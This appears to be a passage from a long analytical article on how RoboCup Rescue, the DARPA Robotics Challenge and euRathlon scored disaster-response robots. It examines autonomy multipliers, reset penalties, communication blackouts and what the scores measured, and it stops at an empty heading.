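Four of the 14 victims in a full arena were in the yellow area, where only fully autonomous robots could score. The robot had to search by itself, detect more than one sign of life in the same place and drive right up to the victim before it called the operator. A false alarm, such as a heating pad on its own, carried a one-minute penalty. If the judge accepted the find, the operator pressed one key to add the victim to the map, and the robot resumed its search.

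Teams could score two more victims by crossing a zone where the operator could not use the radio. The operator drove the robot to the edge and started a simple behaviour, such as following a wall, to take it through. On the far side, the operator took control again and looked for the victim. The same victim counted a second time if the robot came back through the zone unaided. This was an easier way for teams to start using autonomy than the yellow area, because the robot had to drive a few turns without help but did not have to recognise anything.

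Teleoperated robots could also look for the remaining eight victims, which were in the orange and red areas. A team without autonomy therefore lost nothing until it had found all eight. About half the teams typically reached the semi-finals, which took around two victims per mission. For a middling team, better remote driving was probably an easier way to advance than autonomy.

Operators also knew before each mission where the victims were, so a teleoperated mission hardly tested searching. Because the organisers moved the victims between rounds, a successful team still had to reach every part of the arena.

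A typical event began with more than 20 teams. Each team ran four 15-minute missions in half-size arenas and could drop its worst result. About ten teams went on to two 25-minute semi-final missions, and three to a single final. If a robot got stuck and the team asked for a reset, the team lost all the victims and maps it had collected in that mission and started again with the remaining time. A team could avoid this loss by driving the robot back to the start for repairs. These rules discouraged risky attempts late in a mission.

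### From random rubble to standard lanes

The hardest terrain in the red area consisted of *stepfields*, pallets of square wooden posts cut to between 10 and 50 centimetres. The organisers originally arranged the heights at random, which made the surface very difficult to drive on and to understand through a camera. But results varied too much from trial to trial for a standard test, so by 2011 the organisers had switched to symmetric patterns that anyone could describe and rebuild.

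The switch made the tests more reliable but somewhat less valid, because real rubble has no pattern. It also let teams build the terrain at home and practise on it, as the league encourages. DARPA, by contrast, had kept its 2005 desert route secret until race day. A high score in a RoboCup lane is therefore good evidence that a robot can cross that kind of obstacle after practice, but weaker evidence that it could cross an unfamiliar one.

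NIST wanted repeatable designs because it was developing them into standards with ASTM International, which publishes technical test methods. These standards fix the apparatus, procedure and measurement, so that a bomb squad can compare a robot it tested in Canada with one that somebody else tested in Japan. By 2017, 15 facilities worldwide had or were setting up the same tests, according to ASTM International's *Project Report on RoboCupRescue, Nagoya, Japan*.

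In Nagoya, teams completed almost 500 trials in four days, whereas RoCKIn had produced 76 runs. Nagoya could fit in so many because several lanes operated at once and team members refereed each other's trials. Peer refereeing needs fewer staff but gives rivals some influence over the scores. In 2019 RoboCup required referees to complete training and barred them from judging their own team or any team from their own country.

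By 2019 the league had 20 tests for ground robots, in lanes 7.2 metres long and at least 1.1 metres wide. The tests included slaloms, ramps, gravel, stairs with debris, doors, and pipes whose caps the robot had to turn or pull off. However, separate tests can encourage teams to enter a fast chassis with no equipment on it.

The 2019 rules addressed this with a multiplier. Towards the end of each trial, the robot attempted ten small sensing and gripping tasks, and the number it completed multiplied its score for the whole trial, with a minimum factor of one. Eight crossings and five completed tasks gave 40 points, while a robot that could only drive would have needed 40 crossings for the same score. The finals then combined the tests into one large maze, where the robot had to search for victims.

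### Why the league wants ten repetitions

The RoboCup Rescue Robot League's *League Overview* repeats the league's rule of thumb of ten successes, which robots have a chance to meet in the preliminary trials. In 2011, a team whose robot completed ten figure-of-eight laps on the stepfields received a filled-in ASTM test form recording the result.

The statistics give a sense of what ten successes establish. Suppose a robot has a fixed chance p of success and every attempt is independent. The probability of n successes in a row is p^n. If we set this to 5% and solve for p, we get the lowest success rate that remains reasonably plausible after a perfect series:

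p = 0.05^(1/n)

This is 37% for three successes, 74% for ten and 90% for thirty. Ten successes rule out a robot that works only half the time, but they can't distinguish one that fails one time in five from one that almost never fails. The real uncertainty is larger, because ten crossings within one trial share a lane, battery, operator and lighting.

The time limit makes this standard harder for autonomous robots to meet. A trial in 2026 allows ten minutes for up to ten crossings, so a robot that needs three minutes for each can complete at most three. Even if all three succeed, the result is still consistent with a true success rate of 37%. For the 2021 season, the league removed time limits so that robots could complete all their repetitions and autonomous ones could take as long as they needed. The limits were back by 2026, although the league maintained that the trials were not meant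 to be a race.

### From 2:1 to 15:1

| Rules | Reward for autonomy | Cost of a reset |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | points divided by (1 + operators)² | counts as one more operator |
| 2011 | 6 of 14 victims require autonomous driving | points earned so far in the mission |
| 2019 | 2 × points, or 1.5 × for partial autonomy | 2 minutes |
| 2026 | 15 × for a crossing, 10 × or 20 × for arm tasks, 5 × in the maze | at least 2 minutes |

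In 2019 an autonomous crossing earned twice as much as a teleoperated one if the robot did its computing on board. A robot that relied on a computer at the operator's station could earn 1.5 times as much. Officials checked for on-board computing by starting the robot on a short exploration and then switching off the wireless link or pulling out the network plug.

The pandemic forced the 2021 event online, and teams submitted videos filmed from four angles. The league dropped the autonomy multiplier that year because, according to the 2021 rules published under ASTM International's name, nobody could verify levels of autonomy from a video, even one that showed the operator's hands. A multiplier increases the points a team can gain through cheating or an honest misunderstanding, so a referee must be able to see what the operator does.

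The multiplier was much larger when it returned. Under the current rules, in RoboCup Rescue Robot League's *2026 Championship, Icheon, South Korea* (2026), a 20-minute trial consists of ten minutes of driving and ten of work with the arm. In the driving half, the robot makes up to ten *traverses* of one lane, each between marked squares at opposite ends. A teleoperated traverse earns 1 point and an autonomous one earns 15.

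To earn the 15 points for a traverse, the operator must keep both hands off the controls from one end zone to the other. Inside the end zones, the operator may steer, set waypoints and prepare maps. The operator may take over at any time, but the whole traverse then counts as teleoperated and earns 1 point. The robot can try again on the next traverse.

A task earns ten times the points if the operator drives the robot up to it and the arm then works by itself, and twenty times if the robot also drives up by itself. Inspecting a target on one of the harder fixtures, for example, earns 2 points without a multiplier and 20 or 40 with one. The arm must start folded away, and the attempt must begin around at least one corner from the target, so teams can't position the gripper in front of it beforehand.

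Anyone who touches the robot triggers a reset, which lasts at least two minutes. The team carries the robot back to the previous end zone and keeps its points. This penalty is far milder than losing the mission's victims, as in 2011, so teams can reasonably attempt something that often fails.

Teams can earn further points by driving over a worsening radio link. A "radio degradation box" gradually restricts the connection, at worst to 5 megabits per second with 10% of data packets lost and a 100-millisecond delay. An operator can probably still steer under these conditions, though with less confidence. The handicap is optional, whereas DARPA imposed a poor connection on every team in its Robotics Challenge.

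A new rule for 2026 discourages specialisation. Each team gets one preliminary trial in each of the ten lanes and must score in a lane to "unlock" it for the semi-finals and finals. Teams can retry lanes they failed in a last round of up to ten minutes. One teleoperated traverse appears to be enough to unlock a lane, so the rule ensures that robots can cross a wide range of terrain but does not require them to do so autonomously.

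### When an autonomous attempt pays

Whether a multiplier changes a team's behaviour depends on how slow and unreliable its autonomous software is. Suppose teleoperation takes one minute per traverse and always works, while an autonomous attempt takes three minutes and succeeds one time in three. In ten minutes, teleoperation earns 10 points. Autonomy earns on average

(10 / 3) × (1 / 3) × 15 ≈ 17 points

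With a 4:1 multiplier, the same robot would earn only 4.4 points, and the team would do better to steer by hand.

More generally, let p be the autonomous success rate and let T and A be the minutes needed for a teleoperated and an autonomous traverse. Autonomy pays if the multiplier is greater than

A / (p × T)

which is 9 in this example. The same formula gives the success rate a team needs before it should switch to autonomy:

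| Multiplier | Average points from autonomy in 10 minutes | Success rate needed to match teleoperation |
|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 2.2 | impossible |
| 4:1 | 4.4 | 75% |
| 15:1 | 16.7 | 20% |

Under the 2:1 multiplier of 2019, this team would have scored less by switching to autonomy even if the autonomous robot never failed, because it is three times slower. At 15:1, the team should switch while four out of five attempts still fail. The larger multiplier therefore gives teams a reason to try autonomy much earlier in their development, when they have most to learn from trying.

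The result depends on what happens after a failure. If the operator can take over and finish the traverse within the same three minutes, each failure still earns a point and the break-even multiplier falls from 9 to 7. If each failure ends in a two-minute reset, the multiplier needed to break even rises to 13, and the average from autonomy at 15:1 falls to about 11.5 points. Letting the operator take over therefore helps a cautious team almost as much as a large increase in the multiplier.

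Autonomy is also riskier, because only three full attempts fit into ten minutes and the chance that all three fail is 8 in 27, or about 30%. A team that needs a safe result to advance may prefer the certain 10 points, even though its average score would be lower.

The multiplier is awkward for a league that wants to measure reliability, because a robot that fails two times out of three can outscore one that crosses the lane ten times without a fault. A rescue service would surely choose the second robot. The multiplier reflects what the league wants researchers to develop more than what the robots are worth to rescuers today. The league partly makes up for this with separate awards for autonomous driving, autonomous arm work and autonomous mapping, which count only hands-off results. A robot needs at least six autonomous traverses to be eligible for the driving award.

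The way the league combines scores also weakens the multiplier's effect. It divides each team's driving score in a lane by the highest one achieved there. No team can get more than 100% for driving in any lane, so an excellent autonomous run in one lane cannot make up for poor results in the others. Within a lane, however, one team's success with autonomy can greatly reduce a rival's score. If the best team makes four autonomous traverses and earns 60 points, a team that earns 10 points for ten teleoperated traverses gets 17%. If nobody drives autonomously, those same ten traverses may earn 100%.

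The rule books do not record how many teams have tried for the 15 points, so it is unclear whether the higher multiplier has led more teams to attempt autonomy. About one team in five attempted it in 2003, when the formula amounted to 4:1.

### What the 15 points measure

Teams may map the lanes in advance, even for the semi-finals and finals. A robot with a finished map doesn't have to explore, but it must still work out where it is, follow a planned path and keep its footing, which is hard on steep ramps or loose gravel. As in DARPA's desert races, people can do much of the planning beforehand.

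The maze is the only part of the course that the league forbids teams to map in advance, so the robot has to cope with a layout it has not seen. A robot that explores the maze without any intervention earns a multiplier of 5, and one teleoperated over the degraded link earns 2. This bonus for autonomy is smaller than the one in the lanes, which gives a team that wants the largest multiplier reason to work on the lanes first. The maze may still be as attractive, since driving there may be easier for software than crossing a stepfield.

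Scoring in the maze has become more objective since 2003, when judges graded maps in three steps according to how much a person had helped to draw them. The league now compares the robot's three-dimensional map with its own *ground truth*, the organiser's record of the correct answer. Before any bonus, the map's score is

C / (1 + E)

where C is the share of the maze it covers and E the average error in metres. A map that covers 90% of the maze with an average error of half a metre scores 0.6. The formula rewards accuracy and coverage together, so a robot gains little by racing through every corridor if its map becomes badly distorted. The robot also reports objects such as hazard signs and a doll that stands in for a victim, and it loses points when it puts them in the wrong place.

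### From the lanes to Fukushima

The league began just before the attacks of September 2001. Rescuers used robots in the ruins of the World Trade Center, and the league concedes that the robots "didn't do so well". It has since tried to connect its tests to real emergencies. In 2011, the best performers could join exercises at training sites for emergency responders, and the arena included wrecked vehicles so that organisers could begin to compare results in the lanes with those in a less orderly setting.

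ASTM International reports that several award winners became commercial products for bomb squads and soldiers. After the 2017 championship, a bomb squad from Washington, D.C., came to NIST for training with two newly bought robots of a model that had won an award in 2006. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the scores predict usefulness, because it comes from an organiser and there are no matching figures for robots that scored badly. Bomb squads also use the same tests to choose robots and train operators, so their purchases are not an independent check.

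The nuclear accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 was a harder test. Quince, a tracked rescue robot, went to the plant that June. The Japanese researchers who developed it included Satoshi Tadokoro, a co-founder of the league. Quince climbed stairs inside the reactor buildings, took pictures and measured radiation where people could not safely stay for long. In October its communication cable failed, and its operators had to abandon it on the third floor of the Unit 2 building.

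Quince's missions support the league's long emphasis on stairs and on driving by camera from a distance, but not a large autonomy multiplier, since people steered the robot throughout. However, Quince might have been saved if it could have found its own way back after the cable failed, which is the kind of ability the radio drop-out zone was designed to encourage. It is also impossible to judge the league's ranking from Quince alone, because no lower-scoring entrant attempted the same missions.

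A test lane can leave out important difficulties, such as those of dragging a cable over a long route. Several robots snagged their cables in 2003. Teams may always use a cable in the 2026 lanes, with a helper at the entrance to manage it, but a cable that causes little trouble over a few metres of lane can behave very differently when a robot drags it around corners and up several flights of stairs.

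## The DARPA Robotics Challenge: points, falls and operators on a poor connection

The Fukushima accident also led DARPA to hold a competition for disaster robots. The DARPA Robotics Challenge ran from 2012 to 2015 and called for robots that could work in buildings made for people, using ordinary doors, stairs and tools. One of its main aims was supervised autonomy. DARPA gave the example of an operator who tells the robot "Open the door" and leaves it to find the handle, apply the right force and move its limbs.

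RoboCup Rescue encourages autonomy with a points multiplier. In its final event, DARPA instead gave operators a connection so poor that steering the robot by hand would be slow. DARPA reached this design in three stages, each scored differently.

| | Simulation, June 2013 | Trials, December 2013 | Finals, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 26 | 16 | 23 |
| Tasks | 3, with five runs of each | 8 separate tasks, one attempt at each | 8 in one run, with two runs |
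| Time limit | 30 minutes per run | 30 minutes per task | 60 minutes for all eight |
| Points | share of each task completed | up to 4 per task | 1 per task |
| Cost of physical help | not applicable | a bonus point | at least 10 minutes |

### Counting bits in the simulation round

In the first stage, teams wrote software for a simulated robot that had to drive a utility vehicle, walk over increasingly rough ground and connect a hose to a spigot. Pellerin (2013) reported 26 teams from eight countries in *Eight Teams Earn DARPA Funds for 2014 Robotics Finals*. The best teams would receive a real robot from DARPA for the next stage.

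The November 2012 draft of DARPA's *Virtual Robotics Challenge Rules* ranked teams by how much of each task they completed. If teams tied, the one that had sent fewer bits between its operators and the robot's own software, counting both directions, ranked higher. Time was the last criterion. DARPA explained that communication is scarce in a disaster and that data volume is "a surrogate for 'autonomy'".

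The bit count is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because a team that compresses its camera images better sends fewer bits without making its robot any more autonomous. It also had little effect on the ranking, because it mattered only when teams tied. A robot that stopped partway through the driving or walking task earned a percentage for the distance it covered, so exact ties were likely only between teams that completed everything.

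In other respects, this stage measured the teams more carefully than the other two. Each task had five runs, which differed in object positions, friction and connection quality. Every team faced the same five versions, and its best four runs counted. A robot that suffered three severe shocks, such as falls, scored nothing for that run. DARPA could give each team 15 runs because simulated robots don't need repairs or a stadium.

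### Partial points at the Trials

*NIST readies tests for DARPA robotics challenge* (Bello, 2013) describes how NIST turned eight tasks from the Fukushima response into standardised tests for the Trials, held at a Florida speedway. The robots drove a vehicle and got out of it, crossed rough terrain, cleared debris from a doorway, opened doors, climbed a ladder, cut through a wall, connected a fire hose and closed valves. DARPA allowed half an hour for each task because the robots were still "slow and unsteady" (DARPA, 2013).

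Each task had three parts worth a point each, such as three doors to open. A robot that completed all three without anyone touching it earned a fourth point, for a maximum of 32 over the eight tasks. Physical help therefore reduced a successful team's score on a task from four points to three, but a team that could open only two of the three doors lost no points by helping its robot.

SCHAFT, a Japanese company, won the 2013 trials with 27 points, ahead of IHMC Robotics with 20, Tartan Rescue with 18 and MIT with 16. Of the 16 teams whose scores Hetherington (2013) lists in *DARPA Trials 2013*, 13 earned points, and the median score was 8.5. Only four teams earned any points for driving, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*.

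Scoring each task separately also revealed strengths that the totals hid. In DARPA's published results (2013), WRECS, which had 11 points overall, was the best team at the vehicle task, and THOR, which had 8, was the best at the valve task. Someone choosing a robot to close a valve in a power station would want to know about THOR's result, even though the team finished far down the table.

Gill Pratt, who managed the programme for DARPA, had said he would be thrilled if one team earned half the points, and four did. But the robots had power cords, and safety lines caught them when they fell. Robohub's *DARPA announces new challenges, teams, and research goals for the DRC's finale* (2014) describes robots that moved painfully slowly under careful remote control and still hung from their lines quite often.

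### Eight tasks in one hour

Pratt wanted the Finals to push teams away from controlling individual joints. In June 2014, DARPA announced that the robots would have no cables, that they would have about one hour instead of four to complete all the tasks, and that any robot that fell would have to get up without help.

DARPA later dropped the ban on help. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, published about a month after the Finals, describes a telephone briefing in March 2015 at which Pratt first repeated the ban, then conceded that teams might be able to lift a fallen robot for a time penalty. Lifting the robot would roughly represent rescuers sending in a second robot when the first fails. The comparison is generous, since a real replacement would have to start again from the entrance, and the first robot might be lying in the doorway.

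Pratt and other organisers set out the final rules in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2018), a volume edited by Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma. At a fairground in Pomona, California, each robot had to:

1. drive a utility vehicle down a lane partly blocked by barriers
2. get out of the vehicle
3. open a door and go through it
4. turn a valve by a full circle
5. cut a hole in a plasterboard wall
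6. complete a surprise task
7. cross a patch of rubble
8. climb four steps

Each task was worth one point, with no partial credit. Teams could do the valve, wall, surprise and rubble tasks in any order and skip any of them. Each team had one run on 5 June and another on 6 June, and only the better run counted. Teams with equal points were ranked by when they earned their last point.

| Team | Points | Time | How the robot moved |
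|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 8 | 44:28 | walked, or knelt and rolled |
| IHMC Robotics | 8 | 50:26 | walked on two legs |
| Tartan Rescue | 8 | 55:15 | tracks on its limbs |
| NimbRo Rescue | 7 | 34:00 | wheels on its legs |
| RoboSimian | 7 | 47:59 | four limbs and wheels |
| MIT | 7 | 50:25 | walked on two legs |
| WPI-CMU | 7 | 56:06 | walked on two legs |

The top three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $500,000. Nineteen of the 23 teams scored, and ten each earned more than half the available points. The teams collected 93 of a possible 184 points in their better runs. The wall task yielded the fewest, and many teams skipped it, which was sensible because a hard task was worth no more points than an easy one.

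### When a reset cost points

After a reset, a team had to wait at least ten minutes before its robot could continue. It kept its points and the clock kept running. Suppose a robot needs W minutes of working time for all the tasks it is able to do, and its team takes R resets. The resets cost no points as long as

W + 10R ≤ 60

Within the 60-minute limit, time mattered only for breaking ties. With one more reset in its best run, KAIST would have finished at 54:28, still with eight points but behind IHMC, and won $1 million less. One more reset for IHMC would have moved its last point to 60:26, which was 26 seconds too late to count, and IHMC would probably have won no prize.

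Weaker teams had much less to lose from resets. THOR earned its three points in under 28 minutes, so it could have taken three more resets and still kept all its points. The penalty was therefore harshest for robots that could do the entire course, although weaker robots were hardly less likely to need rescuing in a real disaster.

Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, was the only one to get up after a fall without physical help. It weighed 443 pounds and moved on tracks, and Pratt had cited it as a robot that essentially could not fall. On the first day it toppled in the doorway, where the slope of the ground changed by two or three degrees. Its operators took several minutes to get it back on all fours. Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session* reports that it ended the day as the only robot with all eight points.

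CHIMP finished with 4 minutes and 45 seconds to spare. A reset would have replaced the time it spent getting up with a ten-minute wait, so getting up unaided saved the eighth point only if it took less than about five and a quarter minutes. The rules gave no other credit for it, even though a robot is far more useful in a radioactive building if it can get up by itself.

A team that did not want its robot to try getting out of the vehicle could call a reset after driving and have people lift it out. The team then lost ten minutes and the point for that task. On at least one occasion, a robot fell out of the vehicle and still earned the point, because judges only had to see that every part of the robot touching the ground was inside a marked square. Popular Science reports that nearly every team whose robot fell during the Finals accepted the ten-minute penalty, some several times.

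### Blackouts and the supervised robot

In Robohub's *DARPA's Robotics Challenge*, Pratt asks people to look beyond the robots and focus on the bad connection, which he considered the most important part of the contest. His team reasoned that if two robots do the same task in the same time, the one that exchanges less data with its operators is more autonomous. The simulation rules had counted the bits exchanged, but in the Finals DARPA limited how much data could be sent.

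Operators sat where they could not see the course and had two links to the robot:

- **A narrow link** worked in both directions at all times and carried 9,600 bits per second.
- **A wide link** carried about 300 million bits per second, but only from the robot to the operators. It stayed open while the robot was nominally outdoors, for the vehicle, door and stairs. During the four "indoor" tasks it opened for one second at a time, with blackouts of 1 to 30 seconds in between.

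When the fast link opened for one second, it could deliver 37.5 megabytes, enough for sharp pictures and a detailed three-dimensional scan. During a 30-second blackout, the narrow link could carry only 36 kilobytes, about the size of one small, heavily compressed photograph. Operators could send a command at any time, but often had to wait for a good view of the result.

This made step-by-step control very slow. Suppose the average blackout lasts 20 seconds and an operator guides the robot's hand to a valve with 40 small corrections, each after a fresh look. The operator would spend about 13 minutes waiting. If the software planned each movement and the operator needed only four commands, the wait would be 80 seconds. The blackouts therefore rewarded autonomy without requiring judges to decide how autonomous each robot was. The difficulty of judging this had led RoboCup Rescue to suspend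 its multiplier when the event went online.

For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected reports from many of the teams and found that most divided the work between operator and robot in a similar way, which suited these conditions. The operator marked an object, such as the valve, in a picture or a scan. In many teams, software then worked out its exact position and size. The robot planned and made the movement, and kept its own balance. Before a robot walked, the operator could usually adjust its planned footsteps.

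This is a limited form of supervised autonomy. Most robots had a single plan written for each task and practised at home. None could take an instruction to turn a particular valve, find the valve on a map of the building and choose a suitable method from a library of plans. Spenko and colleagues judged the autonomy "relatively modest" because robots generally did only simple things, such as reaching for a valve, without direct help. The organisers said the challenge had advanced supervised autonomy, but they agreed that no robot was fully autonomous.

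DARPA had weakened the incentive by steadily shortening the blackouts during the run and ending them after about 45 minutes, so that teams relying on plain teleoperation could also score. Teams that reached the indoor tasks late, perhaps after a reset, therefore had a better connection than teams that arrived early. KAIST did not benefit from the end of the blackouts because it had already finished its winning run.

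Another gap, which Spenko and colleagues point out, was that DARPA did not limit the number of operators. One person can study the latest scan while another prepares the next command, so a team can cope with blackouts by adding people as well as by improving its software. RoboCup Rescue's 2003 formula would have heavily penalized adding people.

Atkeson and colleagues concluded that teams had made up for weak perception and autonomy by relying too much on their operators and the narrow link. A stricter test might also have cut the narrow link for a few minutes at a time. DARPA did this once by accident on the second day, when the WPI-CMU team lost all contact with its robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where it should have had a full connection. The robot stood still during that time. The team later wrote that it could easily have programmed the robot to continue by itself.

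### Robots that knelt and rolled

KAIST, from South Korea, had scored only 8 of 32 points at the Trials. Its engineers noticed there that robots with wheels had an advantage on flat floors, so for the Finals they built a humanoid, DRC-Hubo+, with wheels at its knees. It knelt to roll between tasks and stood to climb the stairs. The design suited the course very well because most of the ground was flat.

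Even the rubble task could be done on wheels. A robot earned one point for either crossing a field of tilted concrete blocks or getting through loose pipes, planks and trusses. Robots with wheels or tracks chose the loose debris, which proved easy to push aside, while every two-legged robot that got that far chose the blocks. The organisers acknowledged that harder debris might have favoured walking robots. RoboSimian and NimbRo attempted neither the blocks nor the stairs, and each still earned seven points.

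Atkeson and colleagues name five robots that successfully combined limbs with wheels or tracks, all of which scored between six and eight points. But Aero, another wheeled robot, fell and scored nothing. It is unclear how well these designs would do in a collapsed building, which might have little flat floor to roll on.

The Finals help to separate the effect of the robot from that of the team, because seven teams used Atlas, a humanoid that Boston Dynamics built and DARPA supplied to most of them. The robots differed in hands and sensors but had nearly the same body. The teams scored 8, 7, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 0, which covers the full range of scores in the competition, so software, operators and luck must have mattered at least as much as the choice of body.

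### Why going slowly made sense

In informal tests, an unathletic person could do the whole course in about two minutes, some 20 times faster than KAIST. Popular Science describes the winning robot standing motionless in front of the door for several minutes before turning the handle. The organisers say the robots were slow because operators needed time to understand the scene and because the robots themselves moved slowly, since most kept their weight safely over their feet at all times.

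The scoring rule made caution worthwhile. A team that cut its robot's expected falls from one per run to one every two runs would save five minutes of resets on average. It could spend that time on careful movement without finishing any later, and its robot would suffer less damage. Speed only broke ties on points, so a team with time left over had little reason to risk a fall.

Robots fell 14 times on the first day and 12 times on the second, for a total of 26 falls in at most 46 official runs. People had to lift the robot after every fall except CHIMP's. The organisers had asked teams that joined after the Trials to show that their robots could get up from the ground, but had not required them to show that the robots could survive a fall. None of these teams' robots got up after a fall in Pomona.

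### Operators' mistakes

The two teams with members from Carnegie Mellon disagreed about the cause of the falls. Tartan Rescue tried to be fast, and its robot, CHIMP, fell and performed very differently on the two days. WPI-CMU deliberately went slowly with its two-legged Atlas, which never fell and performed about the same on both days. One theory was that CHIMP would have been just as consistent if it had gone as slowly.

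Atkeson and colleagues, of the WPI-CMU team, checked this theory against the teams' reports and the videos. They found no sign that any robot had fallen because it moved too fast. Hurrying had affected the operators instead. Even the top six teams, the best and most practised crews, had each made at least one major operator error that caused a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. The teams volunteered these reports, so the count may be too low, and there is no equally clear figure for the other 17.

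Operators' errors were only part of the problem:

- **Small changes to the course.** KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain.
- **Software bugs.** IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had bugs that they had missed despite extensive testing on copies of the course. One of them contributed to IHMC's fall on the stairs on the first day.
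- **Hardware.** WPI-CMU's Atlas typically ran for hours, or at most days, before some part failed. Motors in its forearms overheated and shut down.

The trouble with small changes suggests that the score partly measured how well teams had rehearsed. Teams knew seven of the eight tasks well enough to build copies and practise on them. A robot that has learned to cut a wall only with a familiar drill bit might fail with whatever tool it finds in a damaged power station. The surprise task was meant to test how robots handled unfamiliar conditions, but it was worth only one of the eight points.

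WPI-CMU assumed that mistakes would happen and aimed to catch them early, as Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe in *No Falls, No Resets*. The robot's software continuously estimated the "capture point", roughly where the robot would have to step to come to a stop, and corrected the estimate for outside forces, such as a wall pushing against the drill. When the point came too close to the edge of the area under the feet, the robot froze and waited for its operator.

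During the drilling task, the robot began to push itself over backwards or forwards in this way. It froze, and the operator moved it back to safety. The method suited a robot with a poor connection because the software only had to stop the robot in time, and a person could then work out what was wrong.

Better interfaces may also help. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, compared how teams controlled their robots with their task attempts, times and critical incidents. Teams tended to do better if they balanced the work between operator and robot and combined data from several sensors into views the operator could see from different angles. This is a correlation among a few teams. The organisers point out that the top three also had full-time professional staff and had taken part from the beginning, so good interfaces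 may partly reflect good funding.

### How much the ranking depended on chance

The organisers wrote that chance played "a significant role" in the final ranking because each team had only two runs. They would have preferred ten or more, following RoboCup Rescue's rule of thumb, but this would have lengthened the event from two days to two weeks.

Counting only the better run also hid how consistent the robots were. Atkeson and colleagues argue that a disaster robot is useless if people have to rescue it. They say that, of the teams that attempted all the tasks, only Tartan Rescue and WPI-CMU, which came third and seventh, would have survived both days without such help. This judgement favours Atkeson's own team, but the standard is reasonable, and the top two teams did not meet it.

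The six-minute loss of contact, caused by a fault in the organiser's radio equipment, probably also put WPI-CMU behind MIT in the ranking. WPI-CMU's first run lasted almost the full hour, so its official time of 56:06 must come from the second day. A time six minutes shorter would have put it in sixth place, 19 seconds ahead of MIT.

Larger differences in Trials scores were more likely to recur at the Finals. Of the teams that entered both events, the four with the highest Trials scores (IHMC, Tartan Rescue, MIT and RoboSimian) each earned seven or eight points at the Finals 18 months later. Trooper and ViGIR, which had scored nine and eight at the Trials, earned two and three. KAIST was the major exception, though it had rebuilt its robot between the two events. SCHAFT can't be compared because it withdrew after Google bought it.

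### Whether DARPA diluted the tasks

Popular Science called the challenge a failure by its own standards. The magazine compared the tasks DARPA had announced in 2012 with those in Pomona and found that every task except the door had become easier.

| Announced in 2012 | Finals in 2015 |
|---|---|
| get into a utility vehicle and drive it | start in the seat of a vehicle the team may adapt |
| cross rubble, and clear debris from a doorway | push through light debris or cross tilted blocks |
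| open a door and go in | the same |
| climb an industrial ladder and cross a walkway | climb four steps |
| break through a concrete panel | cut a 20-centimetre circle out of plasterboard |
| find a leaking pipe among many and close its valve | turn the only valve on the course |
| replace a cooling pump | pull a switch, or move a plug held by magnets |

The comparison is largely fair. The article is wrong that the robots had screwdrivers instead of cutting tools, since teams could choose between a drill with a cutting bit and a small power saw. But plasterboard is still much easier to cut than concrete. The article also leaves out some ways the Finals were harder than the Trials. The robots had to work without cables or safety lines, and they had a quarter of the time.

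The organisers regarded the event as a baseline that replaced science fiction with facts about what robots could do. They also noted that scores from zero to eight separated the teams reasonably well. This is a good argument for easier tasks. If DARPA had kept the ladder, the concrete and the pump, many more teams might have scored zero, making the ranking as uninformative as that of the 2004 desert race. But KAIST's perfect score of eight shows only that a robot could complete this easier course with human help, and Atkeson and colleagues doubted that any of the robots could have coped with the real site at Fukushima.

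Popular Science argued that the rules had encouraged fragile designs, because a robot that never fell could win without being able to survive a fall. KAIST had not prepared a way for its robot to get up. The article proposed a second competition in which every robot would have to fall. Atkeson and colleagues also thought that engineers must design robots from the start to survive falls, with lighter bodies and soft padding, and they expected dramatic improvements if DARPA held further rounds.

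DARPA replied on its website that it had never planned to continue after the Finals. It had repeated its desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, but it did not hold another Finals for the disaster robots, so there is no comparable result to show how many of the 26 falls another year or two of work would have prevented.

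## euRathlon: scoring land, sea and air robots that must cooperate

Each robot in the DARPA Robotics Challenge worked alone. In September 2015, three months after the Finals, the EU-funded competition euRathlon set a task that no single robot could finish. A team needed robots on land, in the air and under water, and the robots or their operators had to share what they found. Judges can easily see whether a robot has turned a valve, but it is harder to judge how well three robots work together, especially outdoors and with only a few days before prizes are awarded.

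### From single robots to a joint mission

The organisers held a competition for land robots in 2013, one for marine robots in 2014, and one combining land, marine and aerial robots in 2015. At the 2013 event, Shinji Kawatsuma of Japan's atomic energy agency advised, "Don't build robots, build robot systems", according to Robohub's *#eurathlon2015 tests robotic air/land/sea systems in realistic emergency response scenarios* (2015).

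Six teams from five universities entered the 2014 event, according to Marine Technology News' *euRathlon Marine Robot Competitions at CMRE* (2014). Four tried the last scenario, which combined three tasks in 75 minutes, and two completed all three. Robohub's *Winners of euRathlon 2014 sea competition* reports that judges scored the vehicles live from a boat and a sonar cabin. Maps made afterwards from the teams' data showed where the vehicles had gone.

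The 2015 event took place at Piombino, on the Italian coast, where an old building on the shore stood in for a reactor hit by an earthquake and a tsunami. Winfield, Ferri and colleagues (2016), in *The euRathlon 2015 grand challenge*, call it the first outdoor rescue competition in the world to combine land, sea and air robots. Robohub's *euRathlon 2015 announces Grand Challenge winners* (2015) lists three missions, which teams had to finish within 100 minutes, in any order or in parallel:

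- find two missing workers, represented by mannequins that could be inside the building, outside it, floating near the shore or trapped under water
- survey the building for damage, map it, and find an open entrance and a safe path to the machine room
- inspect pipes on land and under water, find the leaks and close the right valves

The third mission depended most on cooperation. Each pipe on land continued under water, with a valve at each end. If either the land robot or the marine robot found a leak, the other needed the pipe's number to find the matching valve. The two robots then had to close their valves at the same time.

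Teams saw drafts of the rules and scoring in advance, but not the positions of the blocked doors or the workers. They received a rough map of the building, with a warning that it might be out of date. This made the task more realistic than the DARPA Finals, where teams had practised seven of the eight tasks on copies of the course.

The 2015 scoring gave bonus points for finding a worker in the first 30 minutes, when a real casualty would have a better chance of survival. It also rewarded autonomy, cooperation and few interventions. It penalized teams for closing the wrong valve, because in the scenario this could reduce the reactor's cooling water.

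### Trials, pairs and the full mission

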